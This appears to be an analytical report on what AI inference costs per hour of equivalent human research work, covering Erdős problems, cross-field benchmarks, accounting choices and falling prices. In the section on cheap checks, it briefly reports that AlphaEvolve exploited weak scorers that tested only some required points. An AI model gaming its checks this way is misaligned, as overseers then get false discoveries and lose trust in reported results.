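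The successes are concentrated in a few problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them every time and never solved 56 others. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems 0.4% of the time in one attempt. This could mean that it can solve 0.4% of problems, or that it has a 0.4% chance on any problem. Rybin thinks it is mostly the first, though he leaves the question partly open. Adamczewski and Bloom's results support him, although they used a different model and harder problems. If he is right, a buyer should spread a first round of attempts over many problems instead of retrying one.

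A problem that one model fails to solve may still be within reach. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, 12 more than GPT-6 Astra solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the 17 were solved in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The number of problems is fixed and public, but calculating a cost per solution would require knowing what everyone spent on all 68.

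These costs are probably higher than they would be for mathematics in general, because the proofs had to be written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof from an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. An agent may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it. But an informal proof would need expert readers, whose time would also cost money.

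### The unit-distance problem

The 18-page proof concerns the unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that a grid was close to the best arrangement, and that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin later refined the proof to give at least n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many n.

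After verifying the proof, OpenAI published a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute (the inference used per attempt). According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart in *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the internal model solved the problem only half the time even with the largest token budget. According to Rybin, success rose faster with longer reasoning than it would have if the same tokens had been used for repeated short attempts.

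Rybin also estimated the cost of the successful run from the 120-page summary of the model's reasoning that OpenAI released. He assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, which is at most one to two million tokens. Two million tokens cost $100 at $50 per million and $540 at GPT-5.5 Pro's price of $270 per million. The factor of 20 is a guess, and a factor of 50 would raise the $100 estimate to $250.

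At $100 to $540 per attempt and a success rate of one half, each proof costs $200 to $1,080. That covers only solving the problem again. OpenAI had already found, by testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", that it could solve this one. If the collection held 100 problems and the model solved only this one (both assumptions are invented), the search cost $10,000 to $54,000.

Costs rise quickly as the search widens. In Rybin's example, a model does 60,000 tokens of reasoning, costing $1.80, in each of ten parallel copies, through ten rounds of writing and checking, in each of ten research directions. He puts the total at $360, but his factors multiply to $3,600. At $3,600 per problem, 100 problems would cost $360,000.

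Knowing the answer also reduces the work needed to solve a problem. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture when a mathematician gave it a small hint. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so just knowing it was false would have saved a great deal of work.

### Successes without failures

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reported AI discoveries that "successes are announced and failures are not." Costs and human guidance often go unreported as well. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. For most of these results, then, the developer has not published the figures needed to calculate a cost per discovery.

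The FrontierMath Erdős data show how much such reporting can understate costs. If a company had made the same attempts and announced only its cheapest solution to each of the five problems, it would have reported costs of $405, $47, $154, $363 and $617, an average of $317. The true cost was at least $44,000, about 140 times that average.

Companies also have commercial reasons to choose what they announce and when. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed the announcement of a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about graphs, to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing is a reason to doubt that announced results are typical, though it has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

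The number of successes can be disputed even when every attempt is listed. In one study that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, an agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, so they covered only seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four of those as unambiguously solved. Georgiev and colleagues set a better example by reporting on all 67 problems they tried with AlphaEvolve, including those where it fell short of known results.

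### Bounding the human-hours

The conversion factor also needs h, the human time for the same result. For closed mathematics problems, researchers can time people as they solve them. For open problems, there are only failed attempts, and hardly anyone logged the hours. In OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Noga Alon says that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry must have thought about the unit-distance problem. Many other Erdős problems received almost no attention until Bloom's website made them better known. People may have spent decades or only a few afternoons working on a problem that has been open for 50 years.

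Past failures can give a lower bound on h. If success is equally likely in every hour of work, and people have spent H hours without success, the average time to a solution is at least about H/3 with 95% confidence. But people may have spent many of those hours trying to prove a false statement, which reveals little about how long a disproof would take. Scientific American reports that mathematicians had put more effort into proving the unit-distance conjecture than into disproving it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had briefly considered an approach similar to the model's but dropped it because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

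Bloom's standard for choosing problems suggests another estimate, which is the time that mathematicians spend per paper in a high-level journal, including their failed projects. An expert could also estimate how long the proof would take to find with a hint, but this gives a low figure because it leaves out the search for the right idea. The table compares these approaches, using invented hours:

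| Basis | Human-hours | Cost per human-hour at $10,200 | At $44,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 hours of past failures | At least 6,700 | At most $1.50 | At most $6.60 |
| Only the 1,000 hours spent on disproof | At least 330 | At most $31 | At most $133 |
| One journal paper | 600 | $17 | $73 |
| Finding the proof with a hint | At least 80 | At most $128 | At most $550 |

The choice of method changes the answer more than 80-fold, far more than the gap between the two costs. The journal-paper estimate is probably the most defensible, since it counts human failures the same way as the AI's and doesn't depend on how famous the problem is. Using that estimate, the cost across all attempts is about the same as a researcher's pay of $75 an hour. The estimate may still be too low for the hardest problems, which can take a mathematician much longer than an average paper.

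Lists of open problems also bias the comparison towards AI. They leave out every problem that people solved quickly, so human performance on the rest is necessarily poor. A fairer test would use problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, does this, and four AI systems together got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems in its second round. If contributors to such a project logged their hours, including time spent on dead ends, researchers could use those hours directly to calculate a conversion factor.

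### Why a cheap check matters

A search can go through 2,000 proposals only because rejecting the bad ones costs almost nothing. If each proposal were a chemical that a laboratory had to test for $500, generating all 2,000 would still cost $160, but testing them would cost $1 million. At three days per test and 20 tests at a time, the testing would also take 300 days. For this reason, Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to tasks that don't need manual experiments.

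The check also has to be accurate, because a large search produces many wrong proposals that it could accept. If only one of the 2,000 proposals is right and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it accepts about 20 false discoveries along with the real one. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited weak checks, such as a scorer that tested only some of the points where a function had to be positive. Noise in the score also produces false discoveries, which is why METR had to rerun apparent gains on NanoGPT dozens of times.

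Lean removes most of this risk for proofs, but other checks are less reliable, even in mathematics. Solutions to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate Epoch AI benchmark, are objects that a specially written program can test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists the benchmark's budget as four runs per problem with up to a million output tokens each, or $80 of output at Opus 5.5 prices. Epoch AI withdrew two of the problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so any money spent on those is lost.

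A scientist with a new theory of a disease usually has neither a scorer nor a proof checker. Testing the theory may take years, and the result may be open to dispute. Outside mathematics and computing, a low cost per proposal is therefore weak evidence about the cost per discovery.

Even when a proof is certain to be correct, the $44,000 per solution does not cover the human work of posing the question or of studying the proof and writing it up. Bloom has written informal accounts of the five solutions, but he regards these accounts as placeholders until experts have studied the solutions and written full papers. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it.

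## How the factor differs between fields and kinds of task

The factors calculated for different kinds of work range from about 9,000 to millions of tokens per hour, and from a few cents to $240. Much of this range comes from differences in counting, so the actual differences between fields are probably much smaller.

### The same agents on different fields

The best way to compare fields is to give the same agents work from several of them under the same rules. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with projects that had each taken an expert days or weeks, drawn from 55 professional subfields. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar strengths and weaknesses, scoring about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and under 25% in education. If an attempt uses the same number of tokens in every field,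 each point of score takes at least two to three times as many tokens in education as in the strongest fields. This estimate is rough because the main results break down token use by difficulty, not by field.

Differences between sciences can look much larger. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which requires agents to operate scientific software, OpenAI's Astra scored about 6% in chemistry and 100% in linguistics, though there were only two linguistics tasks. The choice of model had a clearer effect on cost. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 22.6% at 23 cents per task, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 26.3% at $3.60.

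*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models in one harness on 20 published biology studies. The agents received the raw data, the research objective and the methods, and had to reproduce the study's data files, such as tables of gene activity. The average attempt used 102 million tokens, $43 and 6.8 hours of runtime. About a third of the files matched the published ones closely enough to keep their scientific meaning, which works out at 45 million tokens and $19 per acceptable file. Scores were highest in microbiology, ecology and immunology and lower in neuroscience and cell biology. However, the 20 studies covered nine domains, so one difficult study could account for a domain's low score.

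The average cost per study differed 367-fold between models, but the cheapest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.00. The models that scored at least 0.40 used between 28 and 179 million tokens per study, a sixfold range.

Tasks within one field can differ far more than that. Koch and colleagues cite GenoTEX, an earlier test of gene-expression analysis in which OpenAI's o1 used 124,000 tokens per task. Their own tasks averaged about 820 times as many. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that o3 solved a third of 102 data-analysis tasks from published papers for $11.69, or 34 cents per solved task if that price covers the whole set. The larger tasks would presumably take people longer too, so we can learn little about the conversion factor from these gaps without human times.

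### Laboratory work that tokens don't buy

In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded token use during a physics experiment. Their system adapted a published imaging method to an instrument that sends light through an optical fibre, which scrambles the image. One agent planned the work, another questioned the plan, and three others controlled the instrument, checked the data and built the model that unscrambled the images.

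The run took 38 steps. The planner and its critic carried out most of the early steps, and the modelling agent carried out most of the later ones. Input made up most of the tokens at each step because the agents kept rereading the source paper, the state of the system and the results.

The agents took only enough measurements to show that the procedure worked. Researchers collected the rest of the training data, and Zeng and colleagues left that work out of the token count. Suppose the planning, coding and analysis would take a physicist 30 hours, collecting the data takes another 50, and the agents use 6 million tokens (all invented figures). The factor for the agents' work is 200,000 tokens per human-hour. Dividing by all 80 hours gives 75,000, but this counts the researchers' 50 hours as work the agents did.

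Using more tokens can still reduce instrument time. In a separate experiment, the agents proposed scanning the whole scene coarsely and then measuring only the interesting part in detail. The system could still recognise what was in the scene at 48.5 frames a second, compared with 0.47 for a full scan. At those speeds, 10,000 frames would take under four minutes instead of about six hours, though in less detail.

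*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that took studies with human participants from the initial idea to a manuscript. It used an average of 32.5 million tokens per study, excluding data collection. The same work can take people weeks to months. If that means 120 to 480 hours of labour, the factor is 68,000 to 270,000 tokens per human-hour. It would be higher if some of that time was spent waiting for participants, because the work would then have taken fewer hours of labour.

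### Analyst work

For office analysis, one forecast of electricity demand first assumed 40 million to 1.3 billion tokens per eight-hour workday, with a central value of about 140 million. The forecaster later cut the central value to around 10 million, mainly because of examples from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries.

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compares the token cost of some of the firm's own tasks with the cost of human labour for the same work. Its examples suggest that eight hours of analyst work costs roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. The firm paid an average of 99 cents per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, so that is about 7 to 30 million tokens. The average price is low because the agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and over 90% of the input comes from the cache.

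The firm's total token use suggests that these examples used unusually few tokens. Its staff average just under 5 billion tokens each per month, or about 240 million per working day. If 7 to 30 million tokens did a day's work, each employee's agents would be doing the work of 8 to 34 analysts. More likely, many of the tokens go to failed attempts, experiments, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The average also includes a few people who use over 100 billion tokens a month. A firm choosing examples to show the value of AI would also tend to pick its successes.

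### The factors in one table

The table includes the main factors from every kind of work. "All" means input plus output tokens. Dollar figures cover only model use, mostly at the prices of the time or at Opus 5.5 prices.

| Task | Model | What the hour is | Tokens per hour | Dollars per hour | Failures charged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics | o3-mini, 2025 | Contest time limit | 30,000 output | $0.13 | Yes |
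| Hour-long software tasks | GPT-5, 2025 | Human-hour | 100,000 to 1 million | $1 to $10 | No |
| Software tasks of 45 minutes and 2 hours | GPT-5, 2025 | Human-hour | Not given | $26 and $240 | Yes, at 50% success |
| Office projects (GDPval) | GPT-5, 2025 | Human-hour | Not given | $0.29 | Yes |
| Software projects (SWE-Marathon) | Several, 2026 | Expert estimate, 40 to 400 hours per project | 68,000 to 680,000, all | Not given | No |
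| Analyst work | Opus 4.7, 2026 | Firm's estimate of labour saved | 0.9 to 3.8 million, all | $0.90 to $3.75 | No |
| Questions across several papers (EpiBench) | GPT-5.2, 2025 | Expert-hour | 130,000 output; 1.5 million, all | $3.20 | Yes |
| Biology studies (BixBench3) | 13 models, 2025–26 | Runtime | 15 million, all | $6.30 | No |
| Studies with human participants | 2025 system | Assumed, 120 to 480 hours per study | 68,000 to 270,000, all | Not given | No |
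| Machine-learning problems (RE-Bench) | 2024 agents | Runtime | 62,000 output; 3.7 million, all | $15 | No |
| Machine-learning experiments (AlphaLab) | GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, 2025–26 | Assumed, one hour per experiment | 20,000 to 68,000 output | $2.40 to $4 | Only within a campaign |
| NanoGPT speedrun at break-even | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 2026 | Recalled human-hour | 120,000 to 360,000 output | $15 to $45 | Only within a run |
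| Kosmos reports | 2025 system | Estimated from papers read and analyses run | Not given | $0.28 to $1.13 | No |
| Finished manuscripts | GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Assumed, 40 hours per paper | 9,300 output | $0.09 to $0.47 | Yes |
| Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Assumed, 600 hours per solution | 130,000 to 850,000 output | $17 (official run) | Yes |

The SWE-Marathon row uses figures that Koch and colleagues quote. Its range comes from dividing the average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt by the shortest and longest expert estimates, so the true average factor lies within that range.

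### Differences that come from accounting

Token counts in the table differ about 1,600-fold, from 9,300 output tokens per hour for manuscripts to 15 million tokens of all kinds for biology studies. But the manuscript row depends on an assumed 40 hours and a weak standard of quality, and the biology row measures runtime. Without the manuscripts, the rows that include failed attempts, count output tokens and don't use runtime range from 30,000 to 850,000 tokens per hour, or about 28-fold. This range is not purely due to differences between fields, because the 600 hours for an Erdős problem are assumed, and the NanoGPT row describes the point at which an agent costs as much as a person, where the token count would be high in any field.

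Several accounting choices can change a factor by as much as that remaining range, or a large part of it. Counting all tokens instead of only output tokens multiplies the factor by about 12 for GPT-5.2 on literature questions and by 300 for the analysts. Using a maintainer's hours instead of an outsider's can multiply it by 5 to 18.

Caching also affects costs for reasons unrelated to the field. In the biology test, GLM 5.2 took only 40% of its input from the cache because several companies shared the work of running it, while the other models averaged 96%. At Opus 5.5 prices, that difference alone would make input seven times as expensive.

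The factor also depends on the pass mark. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas et al., 2026) tested agents on healthcare and finance tasks that would take a professional an estimated average of 13.6 and 16.6 hours, respectively. A typical healthcare task has 47 or 48 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of the time. If the criteria were independent, an agent would reach that pass rate by meeting each one 97% of the time, and allowing two misses would raise the rate to over 80%. Misses probably cluster in the same attempts, which would make the real increase smaller. Formatting rules have similar effects. Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh in the biology test largely because of formatting errors in three studies, and would have ranked second without those studies.

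### Reading, checking, attempts and training

Agents use many more tokens in fields that require more reading, but the cost rises much less. SemiAnalysis's agents read 300 tokens for each one they wrote, compared with about nine for o1 on gene-expression analysis. For the same output, that is 29 times as many tokens in total, but only about five times the cost at Opus 5.5 prices with 96% of the input cached. Large datasets don't necessarily require much more reading, because an agent can process them with a program. The biology studies averaged 67 GB of raw data, which would be billions of tokens if read as text. Larger datasets mainly lowered the success rate, which averaged 0.36 for studies with under 100 GB and 0.10 for the rest.

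Cheap checking mostly saves human time. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) puts the cost of checking one fact at 72.5 cents for a person and at most a third of a cent for a model. If a person had to check every criterion of a healthcare task from Finley and colleagues at 72.5 cents each, checking one attempt would cost $34. Opus 5.5 needs about four attempts per pass, so checking would add $10 per human-hour of accepted work, which is more than the inference cost in most rows of the table. A model could do the checking for about 5 cents per human-hour, if its judgements were reliable enough.

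The number of attempts has the largest effect on cost in the tests that hold the method constant. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in a simple harness on three sets of tasks:

| Set | Tasks | Passed in full | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 22 | 2.5 million | 7.6 million | $6.70 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 13 | 1.0 million | 4.3 million | $5.50 |
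| Last-Exam | 38 | 1 | 3.3 million | 127 million | $107 |

Tokens per attempt differ about threefold between the sets, while tokens per pass differ 30-fold. The last row depends on a single success. A large gap is also partly to be expected, because the hardest set consists of tasks that most agents fail. The comparison still shows that an agent can use a similar number of tokens per attempt on two kinds of work and have very different conversion factors.

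A better model can remove a difference between fields. The median of the 30 model configurations passed 0.6% of attempts in healthcare and 2.5% in finance, which is about one pass per 170 attempts and one per 40. A forecast based on a typical model would therefore conclude that healthcare work needs four times as many attempts. Opus 5.5, the best model, passed about 24% of attempts in both fields, or about one in four.

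Training probably explains many of the failures. Sun and colleagues think agents do worse in some professions partly because developers train them more on tasks close to programming. In about three-quarters of the failures they classified for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. About a third of the public tasks called mainly for graphical software, but agents often wrote scripts instead.

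Supplying missing domain knowledge may reduce the factor. *BrainPilot* (2026) describes a neuroscience system that received such knowledge and completed its tasks at 5% to 56% of the cost of Codex or Claude Code with the same models. If the results were equally good, that would divide the factor by about 2 to 20. However, the system also used a different harness, so the saving can't be credited to knowledge alone. It also ran each task only once and was less reliable on the most open-ended task.

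### A mixed research week

A 40-hour week of desk research might include 10 hours of reading, 12 of coding, 10 of analysis and 8 of writing. The table estimates the inference cost of that week from the factors above:

| Work | Hours | Low rate | High rate | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | $0.24 | $3.20 | $2.40 | $32 |
| Coding | 12 | $1.00 | $26.00 | $12.00 | $312 |
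| Analysis | 10 | $0.88 | $15.70 | $8.80 | $157 |
| Writing | 8 | $0.05 | $1.33 | $0.40 | $11 |
| Total | 40 | | | $23.60 | $512 |

The low rate for reading comes from a hypothetical systematic review in which a model processes each paper separately, and the high rate comes from GPT-5.2's answers to questions across several papers. For coding, the low rate is the bottom of GPT-5's range for hour-long tasks, and the high rate is its rate on 45-minute tasks with failures included. SemiAnalysis's examples give a range of rates for analysis, depending on how they are interpreted. The low rate is the bottom of that range, and the high rate is the top divided by Opus 5.5's 23.9% pass rate in finance.

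The writing rates are based on the cost of AutoResearchClaw's writing stages, which is $2.13 per paper. The low rate assumes that these stages replace 40 hours of work per paper and that every paper is acceptable. The high rate assumes that they replace 8 hours and that two papers in ten are acceptable.

The high total is about 22 times the low one. Coding accounts for 61% of the gap, analysis for 30%, reading for 6% and writing for 2%. Without the charge for failed attempts, the high total would be $208, so failures explain more of the gap than any single kind of work. Task length also matters. If the coding came in two-hour pieces at $240 per human-hour, it would cost $2,880, and the whole week would cost slightly more than the $3,000 a researcher earns at $75 an hour.

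With the token mix that Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents, $23.60 to $512 buys about 55 million to 1.2 billion tokens, or 1.4 to 30 million per human-hour. This conversion is less reliable than the dollar figures because reading and writing use different token mixes than coding does.

The week excludes laboratory work, chip time for experiments and human review. If a researcher spent an hour a day checking the results, that would cost $375 a week, or 94% of the combined bill at the low end and 42% at the high end.

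## How fast the factor is falling

Estimates of how fast AI inference is getting cheaper range from a factor of 1.7 to 900 per year. They measure the prices of different things, mostly tokens or benchmark questions, and none measures the price of research.

In dollars, the conversion factor is the price per token times the tokens per attempt, divided by the product of the success rate and the human-hours. For a given task, the human-hours stay the same, but the other three quantities change with each new model, and those changes can partly cancel out. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini at high reasoning effort generated about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. The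 token count fell nearly ninefold but the cost only about threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled.

A newer model can have lower prices and still cost more per task. Anthropic charged 75% less for cache writes with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. But *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more.

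Raising the success rate from 50% to 100% only halves the cost, and any further saving has to come from using fewer or cheaper tokens.

### The published estimates

The highest figures come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which took scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the token price of models that could match them. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last. Epoch AI has since described the analysis as less than ideal evidence on the cost of a task, because it leaves out how many tokens reasoning models generate.

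Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer, then fitted this equation:

log(cost of run) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c gives the change in cost at a constant score, with scores on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year on graduate-level science, contest mathematics and software issues. The software estimate is the least certain because it is based on only 19 models.

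Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. The factor was 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. They apply the overall rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the rate before 2023 is extrapolated.

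*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, gives a faster rate of decline. It estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a method closer to that of an official price index. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks, to measure how token prices changed at constant capability. They fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

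| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model with a given score | About three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| CatalystNeuro | A task at a given capability | Year to August 2026 | About 30 times |
| Roodman and Bye | A question, answered in the cheapest way that reaches a given score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
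| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

### Why the estimates disagree

In data from Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues, token prices fell faster than the cost of a benchmark run, partly because newer models write more tokens. If a token becomes 50 times cheaper but a model uses five times as many, the run becomes only 10 times cheaper.

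The rate of decline also depends on the level of capability. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In their most striking example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on graduate-level science questions in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a fall of over 80-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across score bands, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

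Zhu's figure is lower partly because his index includes every model on sale, whereas most of the other estimates follow the cheapest. Even when he tracked the cheapest token from any model above the median capability of January 2025, its price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. For models above the 75th percentile, the factor was 2.3.

Some of the apparent fall may come from benchmark questions appearing in training data, which makes newer models look more capable than they are. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on his scale. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but under one method it lowered the annual fall from 2.4 times to 1.5 times. Benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much better the newer ones are. The other estimates could have the same problem, and none has a comparable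 correction.

The choice of period also has a large effect. In Zhu's main index, the entire fall took place in 2025, and half of it came in two months when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. CatalystNeuro describes the decline as accelerating over much the same period. Both could be right, since a task gets cheaper if models use fewer tokens on it, even when token prices stay the same. Zhu's data also stop at about the time in summer 2026 when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

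Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This is only weak evidence that the price hadn't fallen, because his token counts all come from one round of measurements in July or August 2026, which he applied to every earlier month. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so he says his series can't test the 13-fold figure.

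### Fewer tokens or more solved tasks

The success rate and the number of tokens per attempt are easier to separate when every model does the same tasks with the same harness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models this way. It covers three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and adds data from earlier hacking tests.

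The improvement between model generations can be split into three parts. "Reach" is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. "Efficiency" is the number of output tokens it needs to solve one of those tasks, and "reliability" is how often its attempts at them succeed.

| Benchmark | Solves more tasks | Uses fewer tokens per solution | Succeeds more often |
|---|---|---|---|
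| Hacking contests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Command-line work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software issues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health questions | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | Yes | Not established | Yes |

Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark, and did so more reliably on all but one. The evidence for token savings is weakest on the two benchmarks that most resemble scientific reasoning. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate saving. The pattern was much the same on tasks that every model could solve, which suggests that it isn't mainly due to newer models solving harder tasks and so seeming less efficient.

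This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's example, in which the tokens needed for FrontierMath fell almost ninefold in eight months. Effort settings may explain the difference, because McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort, while Epoch AI compared an older model at high effort with a newer one at low effort. A newer model may therefore save many tokens only if the user lowers the effort setting and accepts the same score as before.

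The gains in reliability are also larger than a scientist would see in practice. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and counted the attempt as successful if any answer was correct, even when the model could not identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks.

### A fixed task, the hardest task and the total bill

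A better model can do existing tasks more cheaply and still cost more per human-hour on the harder tasks it makes possible. In an invented example, last year's model completes a one-hour task half the time at $2 an attempt, so each success costs $4. It can't do ten-hour tasks at all. The new model also costs $2 an attempt on the one-hour task but succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs $2.50. It completes a ten-hour task 40% of the time at $60 an attempt, which comes to $150 per success, or $15 per human-hour.

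Only the cost of a fixed task is clearly falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a set of ARC puzzles. Higher spending also explains some of the progress in scores. With the cost of a run held constant, scores on graduate-level science questions rose only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference for contest mathematics and software.

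In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that reaching a given capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI was responding to Ord's argument that high inference costs will persist. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, helps mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs. Users pay for those outputs on every run, whereas a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers. Epoch AI largely accepts this account of how harder tasks become possible, but doubts that the cost stays high.

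A laboratory that runs the same kind of analysis every year benefits from the full decline in cost. But if it always gives the newest model its hardest problems, it keeps paying roughly the initial price, and Ord found the highest hourly costs in that situation.

Total spending depends on how many tasks a laboratory chooses to run as well as on the price of each. Tom's Hardware reports that token use rose more than 25-fold in a year, and that the median OpenAI researcher's daily inference bill rose over 40-fold in less than five months. If the cost of a task falls tenfold but a laboratory runs 25 times as many tasks, its bill rises 2.5-fold, even though matching an hour of human work has become much cheaper.

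### Dollars and FLOP

A task can become cheaper without needing less computation, because chips improve and companies accept thinner margins. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides the improvement into gains in FLOP per dollar, parameters run per FLOP, and work done per parameter. Only the last two reduce the FLOP per task. They include attention methods that need less compute for long texts, and distillation, which trains small models to imitate large ones.

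Gundlach and colleagues estimated the computing part from models with published parameters, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. They divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

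Even this may overstate the fall in FLOP, because it includes anything that gets more output from a chip. Speculative decoding, for example, reduces the chip time per token without reducing the arithmetic. Some of the saving also comes from moving computation from inference to training, which the conversion factor doesn't count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference computation about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much for training.

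The difference between the fall in compute and the fall in price matters when forecasting how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips could run. If the compute needed falls 3.22-fold a year, a task that now takes 10^16 FLOP will take about 10^15 in two years. If its price falls tenfold a year, the task will be 100 times cheaper by then. Using the fall in price to forecast the number of researchers would therefore overestimate it about tenfold.

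### From $10 an hour, two years ahead

The table shows how today's inference cost of $10 per human-hour would fall at three rates of decline. The last column adds ten minutes of checking by a researcher paid $75 an hour, which costs $12.50 and brings today's total to $22.50.

| Annual fall | After one year | After two years | After two years, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $3.33 | $1.11 | $13.61 |
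| 10 times | $1.00 | $0.10 | $12.60 |
| 50 times | $0.20 | $0.004 | $12.50 |

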